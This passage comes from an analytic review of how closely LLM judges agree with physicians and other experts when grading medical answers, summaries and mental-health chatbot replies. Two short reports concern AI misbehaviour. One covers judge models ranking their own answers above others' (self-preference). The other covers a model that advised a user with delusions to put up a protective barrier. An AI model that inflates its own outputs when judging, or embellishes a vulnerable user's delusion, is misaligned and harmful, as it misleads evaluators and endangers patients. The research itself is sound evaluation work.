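The LLMs also came closer than the second panel to the first panel's ranking of the diagnoses. According to the companion paper, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the LLMs' average score had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the first panel's scores, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for the second panel. Of the diagnoses the first panel had considered dangerous, the second panel rated 16.7% at least three points safer, while the LLMs' average score was that much safer for 4.2%. But 16.7% probably means two diagnoses out of twelve, and the second panel, unlike the first, had not seen the full case records.

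### Open models, one hospital, German text

The Essen researchers tested only open-weight models because European data protection law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. Larger commercial models might agree better with experts, but other studies suggest they have similar weaknesses. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), commercial models and specialists compared pairs of answers to doctors' questions. The model judges generally agreed with the specialists about which AI model was best, but not about the rest of the ranking. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.07 for a combined group of judges.

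Newer commercial models can also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own 2.94 places higher. Correcting for the order of the answers did not change the average, and revealing which model had written each answer reduced it only slightly. The study has no physicians' ratings yet, so judges may sometimes have been right to rank their own answers higher.

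Rouillard and colleagues found no self-preference in their three commercial judges. Those judges scored each diagnosis against one written by experts, so stylistic preferences probably had less effect than they would have had if the judges had ranked answers without a reference.

The experts in the audit all came from one hospital, and clinicians elsewhere may judge differently whether a summary is succinct or useful. The discharge summaries are the weakest part of the evidence, because 35 pairs leave a wide margin of error. The audit also had no English documents for comparison, so it can't show whether the judges did worse because the text was German. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) adds evidence from another German-language task, checking answers to medical questions.

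## Answers to medical questions checked against physicians' criteria

A patient's question can have many good answers, so comparing replies with a single reference answer works badly. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) instead uses criteria written by physicians for 5,000 health conversations. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and an LLM judge decides whether that reply meets each criterion. Researchers in several countries have since built similar medical benchmarks.

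### How HealthBench grades a reply

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward content a good reply should contain, and negative points penalise errors and unsafe advice. The reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a reply gives the right emergency advice (+10) but recommends a dangerous dose (−8) and fails to ask about a relevant symptom (worth +5). Its score is (10 − 8) / 15, or 0.13.

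The judge receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion with its points. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, reproduces the judge's instructions. A reply meets a criterion with several parts only if it satisfies all of them, though it need not include every example that follows "such as". For a criterion with negative points, "met" means that the reply has the fault. The prompt includes examples of this case because a judge that confused "met" with "good" would penalise good replies.

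To check the judge, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on whether replies met given criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the public data, which contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 items. An item is one conversation, one reply and one criterion, and 94% of items have verdicts from exactly two physicians. The items use only 34 general criteria, so they don't test the judge on the criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation. The measure of agreement is macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Zheng and colleagues used the same check for their Chinese benchmark.

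### What a macro-F1 of 0.709 means

Borgohain and Mariathas report a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, the judge that OpenAI used. Macro-F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

Both figures are modest. When two raters mark criteria as "met" equally often, Cohen's kappa is 2 × macro-F1 − 1. On that assumption, GPT-4.1's result corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42, and the physicians' range to kappas from 0.14 to 0.46.

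The physicians agreed least on "not met" verdicts. They gave "met" in 77% of their verdicts and disagreed on 22.5% of items. If both physicians in a pair say "met" at that rate and disagree that often, each agrees with about 85% of the other's "met" verdicts but only about 51% of the other's "not met" verdicts.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this disagreement caps the macro-F1 that any judge can reach, and *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* also describes it as a ceiling. As with essay scores, the ceiling is higher than the raters' agreement with each other. Suppose 80% of physicians would mark an item as "met". Two random physicians will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that gives the majority's verdict will agree with a random physician 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 did about as well as an additional physician would have, and a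 better judge could score higher.

### Why the physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in the verdicts and the choice of physician only 2.4%, which means few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular items and to inconsistency in each physician's own verdicts.

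That overstates the disagreement. The statistical model has no separate term for the item, so the remainder also includes real differences in whether replies meet a criterion. Since pairs of physicians disagreed on about 22% of items, disagreement accounts for roughly 60% of the total variance, and real differences between replies account for a little over 20%.

The measured features did little to predict which items physicians would disagree on. Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Disagreement did not differ reliably between any two medical specialties. Criteria that called for a value judgment caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones. The wording and length of the text explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

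Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. On items where the user had left out relevant facts or phrased the question ambiguously, physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was unsettled. Perhaps physicians easily agree that a reply should admit that the evidence is unclear, but not on how many questions it should ask before giving advice.

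Even these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-written questions would help only a little. Some of the remaining variation may come from physicians who would judge the same item differently on another day. No physician judged the same item twice, so it's impossible to separate this inconsistency from lasting differences of opinion.

### Five judges, from lenient to strict

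Agreement statistics may not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Suppose physicians mark 50 of 100 criteria as "met" and 50 as "not met". A lenient judge wrongly accepts 10 of the unmet criteria, and a strict judge wrongly rejects 10 of the met ones. Both have a kappa of 0.80 and a macro-F1 of 0.90, but the lenient judge misses a fifth of the faults, while the strict judge misses none and reports 10 that don't exist.

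Ren (2026, *MAM-AI*) found both types among real judges while developing a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Ren ran five judges on the same 6,853 physician-labelled verdicts from HealthBench. The table covers the items on which the physicians agreed, and they had marked 85% of these as "met". The macro-F1 values can be calculated from the other columns.

| Judge | Agreement where physicians said "met" | Agreement where physicians said "not met" | Overall agreement | Macro-F1 |
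|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.3% | 44.6% | 88.7% | 0.74 |
| Nemotron 253B | 92.9% | 55.3% | 87.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84.0% | 67.9% | 81.6% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.7% | 69.5% | 79.1% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 81.9% | 71.8% | 0.64 |
| Always "met" | 100% | 0% | 85.2% | 0.46 |

Llama 4 had the highest overall agreement with the physicians, but it marked as met more than half of the criteria that they had agreed were unmet. GPT-5 correctly marked 82% of those criteria as not met, but about two thirds of its "not met" verdicts contradicted the physicians. Across all verdicts, it marked criteria as met almost 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did.

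Ren chose GPT-OSS, partly because its share of "met" verdicts was the closest to the physicians' (3.8 points lower) and it can run on the project's own computers. Llama 4 or Nemotron would have been the better choice by macro-F1. Which choice is better depends on which error does more harm. For advice on childbirth, where a missing warning can be fatal, a judge that finds 68% of the faults seems preferable to one that finds 45%, even if it raises more false alarms.

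On narrower questions, GPT-5 came closer to the level of agreement between human raters. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to check answers to real questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families. On 424 criteria, its average kappa with two doctors training in oncology was 0.528, compared with 0.518 between the doctors. Its F1 was slightly lower than theirs (0.838 against 0.855). Given those kappas, the F1 scores are too high to be macro averages, so they probably cover only the "met" verdict. If so, GPT-5's higher kappa and lower F1 would suggest that it was again stricter than the doctors.

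### The Japanese version

Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria to Japanese medicine. Two physicians judged one model-written reply to each conversation, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. Before the group settled them, the two physicians' verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.51 with each other. Against the settled verdicts, nine set-ups of current model judges had macro-F1 scores from 0.795 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8 27B, a fairly small open-weight model that did better without reasoning.

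Every judge therefore seems to have outperformed the physicians, but the scores aren't directly comparable because Hisada and colleagues compared the judges with settled verdicts, which contain fewer random errors than a single physician's. Against the same settled verdicts, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, although these scores are inflated because their own verdicts helped to form the settled ones. In a separate check against individual physicians' verdicts on 52 of the English conversations, the judges scored about 0.67, below the 0.728 between physicians.

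All nine judges also scored the replies too low, by 0.05 to 0.22 on average, where 1 is full marks. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strictest, agreed with the settled verdicts on single criteria better than the physicians agreed with each other, but its total scores were off by an average of 0.261, compared with a difference of 0.235 between the physicians. Errors in the same direction add up over the 13 or so criteria in each conversation, instead of partly cancelling out as errors in both directions do.

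A judge and a physician could agree perfectly on whether a reply met the criteria and still produce a meaningless score if the criteria themselves didn't make sense. For a breastfeeding mother on an antidepressant, the original HealthBench rubric gave 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses, and took away 10 for recommending such changes without first consulting her psychiatrist. Another criterion took away 8 points for giving useful instructions on what to do while waiting for an ambulance. Reviewers flagged 67 of about 1,000 criteria in the Japanese version of HealthBench, and roughly a third of those problems came from the original.

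Translation adds errors of this kind. One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its translated criteria required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. Of 54 replies in Japanese, none earned the points for this, but 48 did after the researchers changed the required number to Japan's 119.

Agreement can be much higher when each criterion tests one specific point. In Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, an automated grader checked one model's replies about Chinese laboratory reports. Its macro-F1 was 0.930 against the majority judgment of three physicians, while the physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with a reference based on the other two. The grader did best on calculations (0.968) and worst on whether the reply had applied medical evidence correctly to the patient (0.848), which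 was also where the physicians agreed least (0.801).

### MedHELM's jury

In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a jury of three LLMs to score open-ended answers with a rubric for each task. They compared the jury's average score with clinicians' ratings of 56 answers and found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.47, against an average of 0.43 between clinicians. They conclude that the jury can stand in for clinicians.

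The evidence for that is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the jury's ICC runs from 0.10 to 0.69 and the result depends on the task. For 25 answers to health questions, the ICC was 0.63 for the jury and 0.52 between clinicians. For 31 summaries of medical consultations, it was 0.31 for the jury and 0.46 between clinicians. BERTScore, a much simpler program that measures how close a text's meaning is to that of a reference answer, reached 0.44 overall and did slightly better than the jury on the health questions.

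These ICCs are also for averaged ratings. If each average combines two sets of scores, the jury's 0.47 corresponds to about 0.31 for a single set. Before calculating the ICC, Bedi and colleagues rescaled every rater's scores to have the same average and spread, so the result can't show whether the jury was as strict as the clinicians.

### A judge that never abstains

MedQADE, the German benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, offers a fairer comparison with physicians. Five LLMs filled in the missing term on 3,800 flashcards that German medical students use, each a statement with one gap. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. All ten physicians rated the answers to a core of 200 questions, and their kappa with each other averaged 0.612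 on that set.

The researchers then compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was about as good as a physician, with a kappa of 0.694 against the majority of all ten. Comparing its score with the 0.612 between pairs of physicians would have made it look better than a physician. The next best judge, GPT-5.4 mini, reached 0.616, and the weakest reached 0.327.

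The best judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Kappa does not reflect this difference because it leaves out abstentions. The physicians' kappa covers only the answers they felt able to judge, while the judges' kappa includes any that they might have done better to abstain on.

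The judges were not necessarily overconfident. Most of the physicians worked in neurology, so they had good reason to abstain on questions from other fields, while an LLM has no specialty. The two smallest models abstained most often, on 4% and 6% of answers, but they were also the least accurate judges. Abstaining is useful when a judge would otherwise get the answer wrong, but the study did not test whether the judges abstained in those cases. If a judge never abstains, however, a hospital cannot use its abstentions to decide which verdicts a physician should check.

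The study also reports that four of five judges accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families accepted those answers. The researchers call this self-preference, but they did not subtract each judge's general leniency. A judge that was lenient towards all answers would show the same gap.

### Calibrating a jury that scores diagnoses

The three LLM judges in the South African study by Rouillard and colleagues were stricter than the panels of specialists. Across 330 diagnoses, the models' average scores were 0.9 to 1.3 points below the panels' scores on a five-point scale, depending on the criterion. The average scores still put the diagnoses in a broadly similar order, so the researchers tried to correct them with isotonic regression.

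Isotonic regression replaces each of a judge's scores with the average score that human raters gave the same items, while ensuring that a higher original score never leads to a lower corrected one. Suppose the panels' averages were 2.1, 3.0, 2.8, 4.0 and 4.6 for diagnoses that a judge had scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The averages for 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the method merges them. If both groups are the same size, a 2 and a 3 each become 2.9. Unlike adding a fixed number of points, this allows a large correction at one end of the scale and a small one at the other.

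The researchers fitted a separate correction for each model and each criterion, then averaged the three corrected scores. They fitted the corrections on four fifths of the diagnoses and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times, to avoid testing any correction on the data used to fit it. The differential diagnosis in the table is the list of conditions that could explain the patient's first symptoms.

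| Criterion | Points below the panels | Typical error (RMSE) | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.89 → 0 | 1.4 → 1.0 | 0.44 → 0.54 | 0.68 → 0.67 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1.27 → 0 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.52 → 0.50 |
| Clinical reasoning | 1.00 → 0 | 1.5 → 1.1 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.66 → 0.63 |
| Patient safety | 0.93 → 0 | 1.7 → 1.3 | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.51 |

Calibration removed the jury's severity and reduced its typical error, but hardly changed the rank correlations. The corrected scores were still fairly imprecise. If the rank correlations are close to ordinary correlations, giving every diagnosis the panels' average score would have produced a typical error of about 1.3 to 1.6 points. The jury's error was no smaller than that before calibration, and 13% to 26% smaller afterwards.

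Rouillard and colleagues also report that the calibrated jury matched or outperformed a second panel of specialists, which had rescored 30 of the diagnoses. But calibration had adjusted the jury to the first panels' standards. The second panel's scores had not been adjusted this way, and 30 diagnoses would be too few to adjust them reliably.

The jury's strictness may have been useful for patient safety, since before calibration the jury rarely rated a dangerous diagnosis as much safer than the first panel had. The three models often made this mistake together, with at least two making it on five of the eight dangerous diagnoses where any of them did. The human reference was also sometimes wrong. In one disputed case, a panel had called a diagnosis dangerous because it left out tuberculosis, although tuberculosis was on the list.

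Calibration raised the jury's safety scores by almost a point on average, so the jury's low rate of missed dangers may not hold for the calibrated scores. A hospital needs the calibrated scores to compare averages with its physicians' scores, but the original, stricter scores may be better for deciding which diagnoses a specialist should recheck.

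## Replies to patients and people in distress

A hospital that runs one chatbot for surgical patients, or a company that tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk, can write narrower grading rules than those of a benchmark that covers all of medicine. Four studies from 2026 tested LLM judges on replies of this kind, and most of their agreement figures are well above those between physicians on HealthBench.

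*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) used 1,285 real exchanges between 112 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic and the hospital's virtual assistant, from March to August 2026. Two physicians independently decided whether each message was within the assistant's scope (care before, during and after a procedure) and whether the assistant had handled it properly, then settled their disagreements. The four possible labels were an in-scope question answered well or badly and an out-of-scope message handled well or badly. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, applied the same rules, set out as a decision tree, with worked examples and the hospital's approved guidance.

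In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 400 questions about eye problems from YouTube comments, using each of four prompts. A senior ophthalmologist and a resident (a doctor in specialist training) rated 640 of the 6,400 answers. They marked accuracy as right or wrong, and completeness and empathy on three-point scales. Three language models served as the judge. Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3 rated every answer, and Llama 3.3 decided the rating when they differed.

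The other two studies concern mental health. The American company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested its validity in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They had LLMs play users at different levels of risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. A psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot checked for suicidal thoughts. The possible ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

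Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, turned published case descriptions into 16 messages from users with delusions or hallucinations. Four models replied to each message, and two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about every reply. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the questions, but the two raters had no clinical training, so the study doesn't really compare judges with clinicians.

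| Study | What the raters labelled | Judge and humans | Between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaco and colleagues | 1,285 exchanges, four labels | 93.1%; kappa 0.852 with the settled verdicts | in an appendix only |
| Bulla and colleagues | accuracy of 640 answers | kappa 0.788 with the senior doctor, 0.745 with the resident | 0.664 |
| | empathy of the same answers | 0.791; 0.736 | 0.650 |
| | completeness of the same answers | 0.436; 0.471 | 0.572 |
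| Bentley and colleagues | 90 conversations on five dimensions | alpha 0.77 to 0.82 with the majority, by model | 0.77 |
| Reese and colleagues | 64 replies on seven criteria | kappa 0.56 to 0.75 with the consensus, by model; 0.74 for a jury of three | 0.80 |

### Does the judge agree better than humans do?

In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o, the main judge, agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. It differed from an individual clinician in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, and two clinicians differed from each other in 229 of 1,350. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.76 when Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as one more rater. GPT-4o reached a higher alpha, 0.81, with the clinicians' majority, but a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's.

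Using a single clinician as the reference gives the same result. GPT-4o's alpha with the psychologist alone was 0.80. The psychologist was the dissenter in only 7 of the 113 ratings on which the three clinicians split two to one. These counts imply that a counsellor or therapist agreed with the psychologist about 86% of the time, which is an alpha of roughly 0.81.

In the psychosis study, the best judge's kappa with the human consensus was 0.75, lower than the 0.80 between the two human raters. The real gap is probably wider. Whenever the raters differed, the consensus matched one of them, so each rater's kappa with the consensus must have been around 0.90.

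The ophthalmology result is harder to explain away, because the judge agreed with each doctor on accuracy more closely than the doctors agreed with each other. The senior ophthalmologist influenced the judge by writing the reference answers it received, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also agreed with the resident more closely than the ophthalmologist did.

The published percentages show more than the kappas do, because they can be used to work out how often the judge was the only rater to disagree. The judge differed from the ophthalmologist on the accuracy of 10.5% of answers and from the resident on 12.5%, and the two doctors differed on 16.2%. Accuracy has only two labels, so whenever the three raters were not unanimous, exactly one of them disagreed with the other two. Each of these answers is counted in two of the three percentages, so the raters were not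 unanimous on half the total, or 19.6% of answers. The doctors differed from each other on 16.2%, so the judge stood alone on the remaining 3.4%. The table gives the same calculation for all three criteria. For empathy and completeness, it assumes that the three raters never gave three different scores.

| Criterion | Judge alone | Senior ophthalmologist alone | Resident alone |
|---|---|---|---|
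| Accuracy | 3% | 7% | 9% |
| Empathy | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Completeness | 15% | 12% | 9% |

On accuracy and empathy, the judge seldom disagreed with both doctors at once. The ophthalmologist was stricter than the resident on all three criteria, and a judge whose standard lies between those of two people will agree with each of them more than they agree with each other. That agreement makes the judge a good compromise, but doesn't show that it was right when the doctors disagreed. On completeness, the judge was the rater that most often differed from the other two.

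The kappa of 0.788 also depends on how Bulla and colleagues chose the 640 answers. They included many that the judge had called inaccurate, so that the two labels were about equally common. Among all 6,400 answers, the judge called fewer than 5% inaccurate. If the judge and the ophthalmologist had disagreed on 10.5% of each kind of answer, their kappa for the full set would be about 0.40. The doctors' kappa with each other would probably fall too, so the judge's might still be higher, but it should be expected to be lower than 0.788 on ordinary answers.

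The main article doesn't allow this comparison for the surgical patients, because it leaves the physicians' agreement with each other to an appendix. The 93.1% figure is well above the 69% that a judge would get by labelling every exchange as a well-answered question. However, the 93.1% may be less precise than its confidence interval suggests, because each patient contributed about 11 exchanges on average and the analysis treats them as independent.

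### Visible behaviours and hidden decisions

Agreement varied more between criteria than between judges in the psychosis study. The jury's kappa with the human consensus was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, and 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion.

To check for a referral, a rater only has to look for a mention of a doctor, therapist, helpline or similar service, and the criterion lists what counts. To check for embellishment, the rater has to work out what the user believes, including what the message only implies, and then decide whether the reply adds anything. For example, under the criterion, a sentence about how distressing it is to feel watched counts as expanding the delusion if the user never mentioned being watched. Some cases are easy to classify, as when a user claimed to have magical powers and Llama advised putting up a protective barrier,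 physical or otherwise. A sympathetic sentence that slightly rewords the user's fear is much harder.

Embellishment may also have been rare. If the humans and the jury each found it in 5 of the 64 replies, but only 2 of those replies were the same, they would give the same verdict on 91% of replies, yet kappa would be only 0.35. The two raters' agreement on this criterion would help to show whether the wording or the rarity explains the low kappa, but Reese and colleagues report their agreement only for all seven criteria together.

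The ophthalmology criteria show that a quality that sounds subjective, such as empathy, can be easier to rate than one that sounds like counting, such as completeness. An answer got the top score for empathy if it explicitly acknowledged the writer's feelings, which is usually visible in a single sentence. For completeness, raters had to identify the medical questions in the comment and judge whether the answer addressed all, some or none of them. YouTube comments often mix questions with the writer's medical history, and Bulla and colleagues think the evaluators differed mainly over which parts were questions.

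Incomplete answers were also the main cause of false alarms at the Mayo Clinic. The judge and the physicians disagreed about whether the question was in scope in only 16 of the 1,285 exchanges. In another 73, they agreed it was in scope but disagreed about whether the answer was good enough, and in 50 of these the judge rejected an answer the physicians had accepted. Half of those 50 answers were relevant but did not address exactly what the patient had asked, such as the timing of a recovery step or the reason for an instruction. Another ten sent the patient to emergency services without addressing the patient's concern.

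The judge was stricter than the physicians about incomplete answers to surgical patients, while the ophthalmology judge was more lenient on completeness than the senior doctor.

The reasons for the "high potential for harm" ratings in the VERA-MH study show the same pattern. Clinicians gave this rating for failing to check whether the user was safe or having suicidal thoughts, and it made up 53% of their ratings on the relevant dimension, compared with 50% of GPT-4o's. They also gave it for diagnosing the user with a mental illness, which made up 10% of their ratings on the relevant dimension but only 1% of GPT-4o's. Perhaps the clinicians classed remarks such as "this sounds like depression" as diagnoses, while GPT-4o classed them as sympathy. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether GPT-4o and the clinicians gave the rating to the same conversations.

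Agreement looks weaker on a wider set of criteria. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with six clinicians in rating answers to questions from Rwandan health workers. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of eleven criteria, and combining judges into juries added only one more.

### What a stricter rubric can settle

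An earlier version of VERA-MH did much worse. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, had 15 clinicians rate simulated conversations with a looser rubric and little training. Two clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time, compared with 17% in the later study. The judge matched individual clinicians on 41% to 60% of conversations, depending on the dimension. It was also much more lenient than the clinicians. It rated 88% of the chatbots' behaviour as best practice, compared with 46% for the clinicians, and never used the most serious label.

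*VERA-MH* (2026), a later description of the test, credits the improvement partly to narrower questions and a fixed order for answering them. But the developers also trained the clinicians more thoroughly, gave them feedback after every 30 conversations and revised the judge, so the two studies can't show how much the rubric alone contributed.

Experience and a short training session are not enough to make experts agree on such replies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session and rated 360 model replies to mental health messages on eight five-point scales. The study did not include an LLM judge. The psychiatrists' overall alpha was 0.15, and the intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales. They differed most on replies about hallucinations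 and suicidal thoughts, the subjects of the two mental health studies above.

Agreement was lowest on whether the reply made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. In interviews, both gave coherent reasons for their standards. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences are genuine disagreements about good care, which averaging the ratings would conceal.

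The VERA-MH rubric settles this question by rating a chatbot "suboptimal" if it does not explicitly disclose that it is an AI or remind the user of it. If the two psychiatrists had used that rubric, they would probably have agreed much more often without either changing their mind about whether the reminder matters, and an LLM judge could have matched them. High agreement under a detailed rubric therefore shows that people and models can apply its rules in the same way, but not whether other clinicians would accept those rules.

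### Missed dangers

As with the five judges that Ren tested on HealthBench, the VERA-MH judge with the highest overall agreement was not the best at finding faults. The clinicians' majority gave the "high potential for harm" rating 106 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha of the four judges (0.82) but found the fewest of these, 82. GPT-5.2 found 90, although its alpha was one of the lowest (0.78). These differences are small.

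Of the 229 disagreements between clinicians, 63 were between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the opposite ends of the scale. Two raters can end up this far apart by differing on a single point, because meeting one harmful criterion is enough for the worst rating on a dimension.

At the Mayo Clinic, the judge accepted 35 of the 357 exchanges that the physicians considered badly handled. The assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could have made the judge too lenient, but it wrongly rejected more replies than it wrongly accepted. Some of the faulty replies were probably easy to spot, because exchanges in which the assistant found no answer also counted as badly handled.

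In all four studies, the people who built the test also ran the validation. In the ophthalmology study, the senior ophthalmologist who wrote the reference answers is also the first author. Spring Health employed all six VERA-MH clinicians, who may share habits that outside clinicians do not. According to the preprint of *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), all its authors hold equity in Spring Health. Both mental health teams have published their conversations and ratings, so outside clinicians could score the same material without access to any patient's records.

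## Typical agreement levels compared, and why the figures differ

In the studies described so far, agreement between LLM judges and human raters ranged from zero to about 0.9. The table compares some of these studies. A range covers several models, themes or raters, and a dash means the study has no comparable figure for human raters.

| Domain | Study and task | Statistic | Judge and humans | Between humans |
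|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Aydın and colleagues: emails by learners of Turkish | QWK | 0.72 | – |
| | Kucia and colleagues: ELLIPSE essays, six traits | QWK | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| | Mathew and colleagues: ASAP school essays | QWK | below 0.30 | 0.72 |
| | Gaggioli and colleagues: Italian psychology essays | QWK | −0.04 to 0.02 | – |
| Education | Fox and colleagues: GCSE English | QWK | 0.75 | 0.65 |
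| | Fox and colleagues: GCSE mathematics | QWK | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| | Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra: geography answers | correlation | 0.87 | – |
| Medical training | Sidali and colleagues: short answers, best model | QWK | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| | Jade and Yartsev: answers on ventilation | ICC | 0.09 | – |
| Medicine | Croxford and colleagues: summaries of patient records | ICC of averaged scores | 0.82 | 0.87 |
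| | Pakull and colleagues: summaries of nursing notes | AC2 | 0.69 to 0.86 | 0.80 |
| | Pakull and colleagues: pairs of discharge summaries | AC1 | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.78 |
| | Borgohain and Mariathas: HealthBench replies | macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.73 |
| | Bedi and colleagues: health answers and summaries | ICC | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| | Bentley and colleagues: chats about suicide risk | alpha | 0.81 | 0.77 |
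| | Bulla and colleagues: accuracy of answers on eye problems | kappa | 0.75 to 0.79 | 0.66 |

The human figure for ELLIPSE comes from Uto.

Comparing the judge's figure with the humans' figure in the same row is safer than comparing rows. Twelve rows have both figures, and in nine of them the gap is 0.14 or less. The gap is wider for the ELLIPSE essays, the ASAP essays and the pairs of discharge summaries, where the judges did worse than the humans. The comparison within rows probably makes the judges look somewhat better than they are, because several of these studies compared the judge with a majority or an average, which is easier to match than one person, and several give the result for the best of many judges.

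### Two reviews of judges in medicine

Li and colleagues, who reviewed 134 medical studies published up to February 2026, collected results for the three statistics that researchers reported most often.

| Statistic | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

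Raw agreement was lowest for GPT-5.2, which used four labels to judge whether a program had linked medical terms to the right concepts. It was highest for a jury of four models that scored multiple-choice questions based on medical guidelines. Correlations tended to be lowest for counselling and for clinical texts rated on several qualities. GPT-4o, from 2024, was the most common judge in the review, so these figures largely describe older models.

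The three medians come from mostly different studies, so they don't show how the statistics relate. The median kappa is only 0.05 below the median raw agreement, but if two labels are equally common, raw agreement of 0.83 gives a kappa of just 0.66. The studies that reported kappa probably had easier tasks or better judges, such as GPT-4o checking the quality of medical images (0.88).

The other review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, covers 49 studies and groups agreement by type of task. Agreement falls steadily as tasks become less structured, but the supplementary tables show that its agreement ranges combine very different measures.

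| Type of task | Agreement | Apparent source of the lowest value | Apparent source of the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured documents | 0.82 to 0.93 | an ICC of 0.818, or 82.2% agreement | 93.1% of outputs "usable" |
| Semi-structured reports and summaries | 0.64 to 0.79 | Kendall's tau of 0.64 | rank correlation of 0.787 |
| Complex reasoning | 0.47 to 0.71 | an ICC of 0.47 | macro-F1 of 0.706 |

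The 93.1% seems to be the share of outputs that were good enough to use, not a measure of agreement between a judge and a human. One of the four studies in the middle group reports an average error, so lower is better. The review also gives a wider range for diagnostic reasoning, up to 0.90, but the 0.90 appears to be a kappa between AI models in a study with no human raters.

The grouping of tasks is loose as well. The "structured documents" category includes a general benchmark of medical questions, and the ICC of 0.47 under "complex reasoning" comes from MedHELM, where more than half of the texts were summaries of consultations. The decline from structured to complex tasks is plausible, because checklists also produced higher agreement than broad judgments in clinical-skills examinations. But these ranges can't show how large the decline is.

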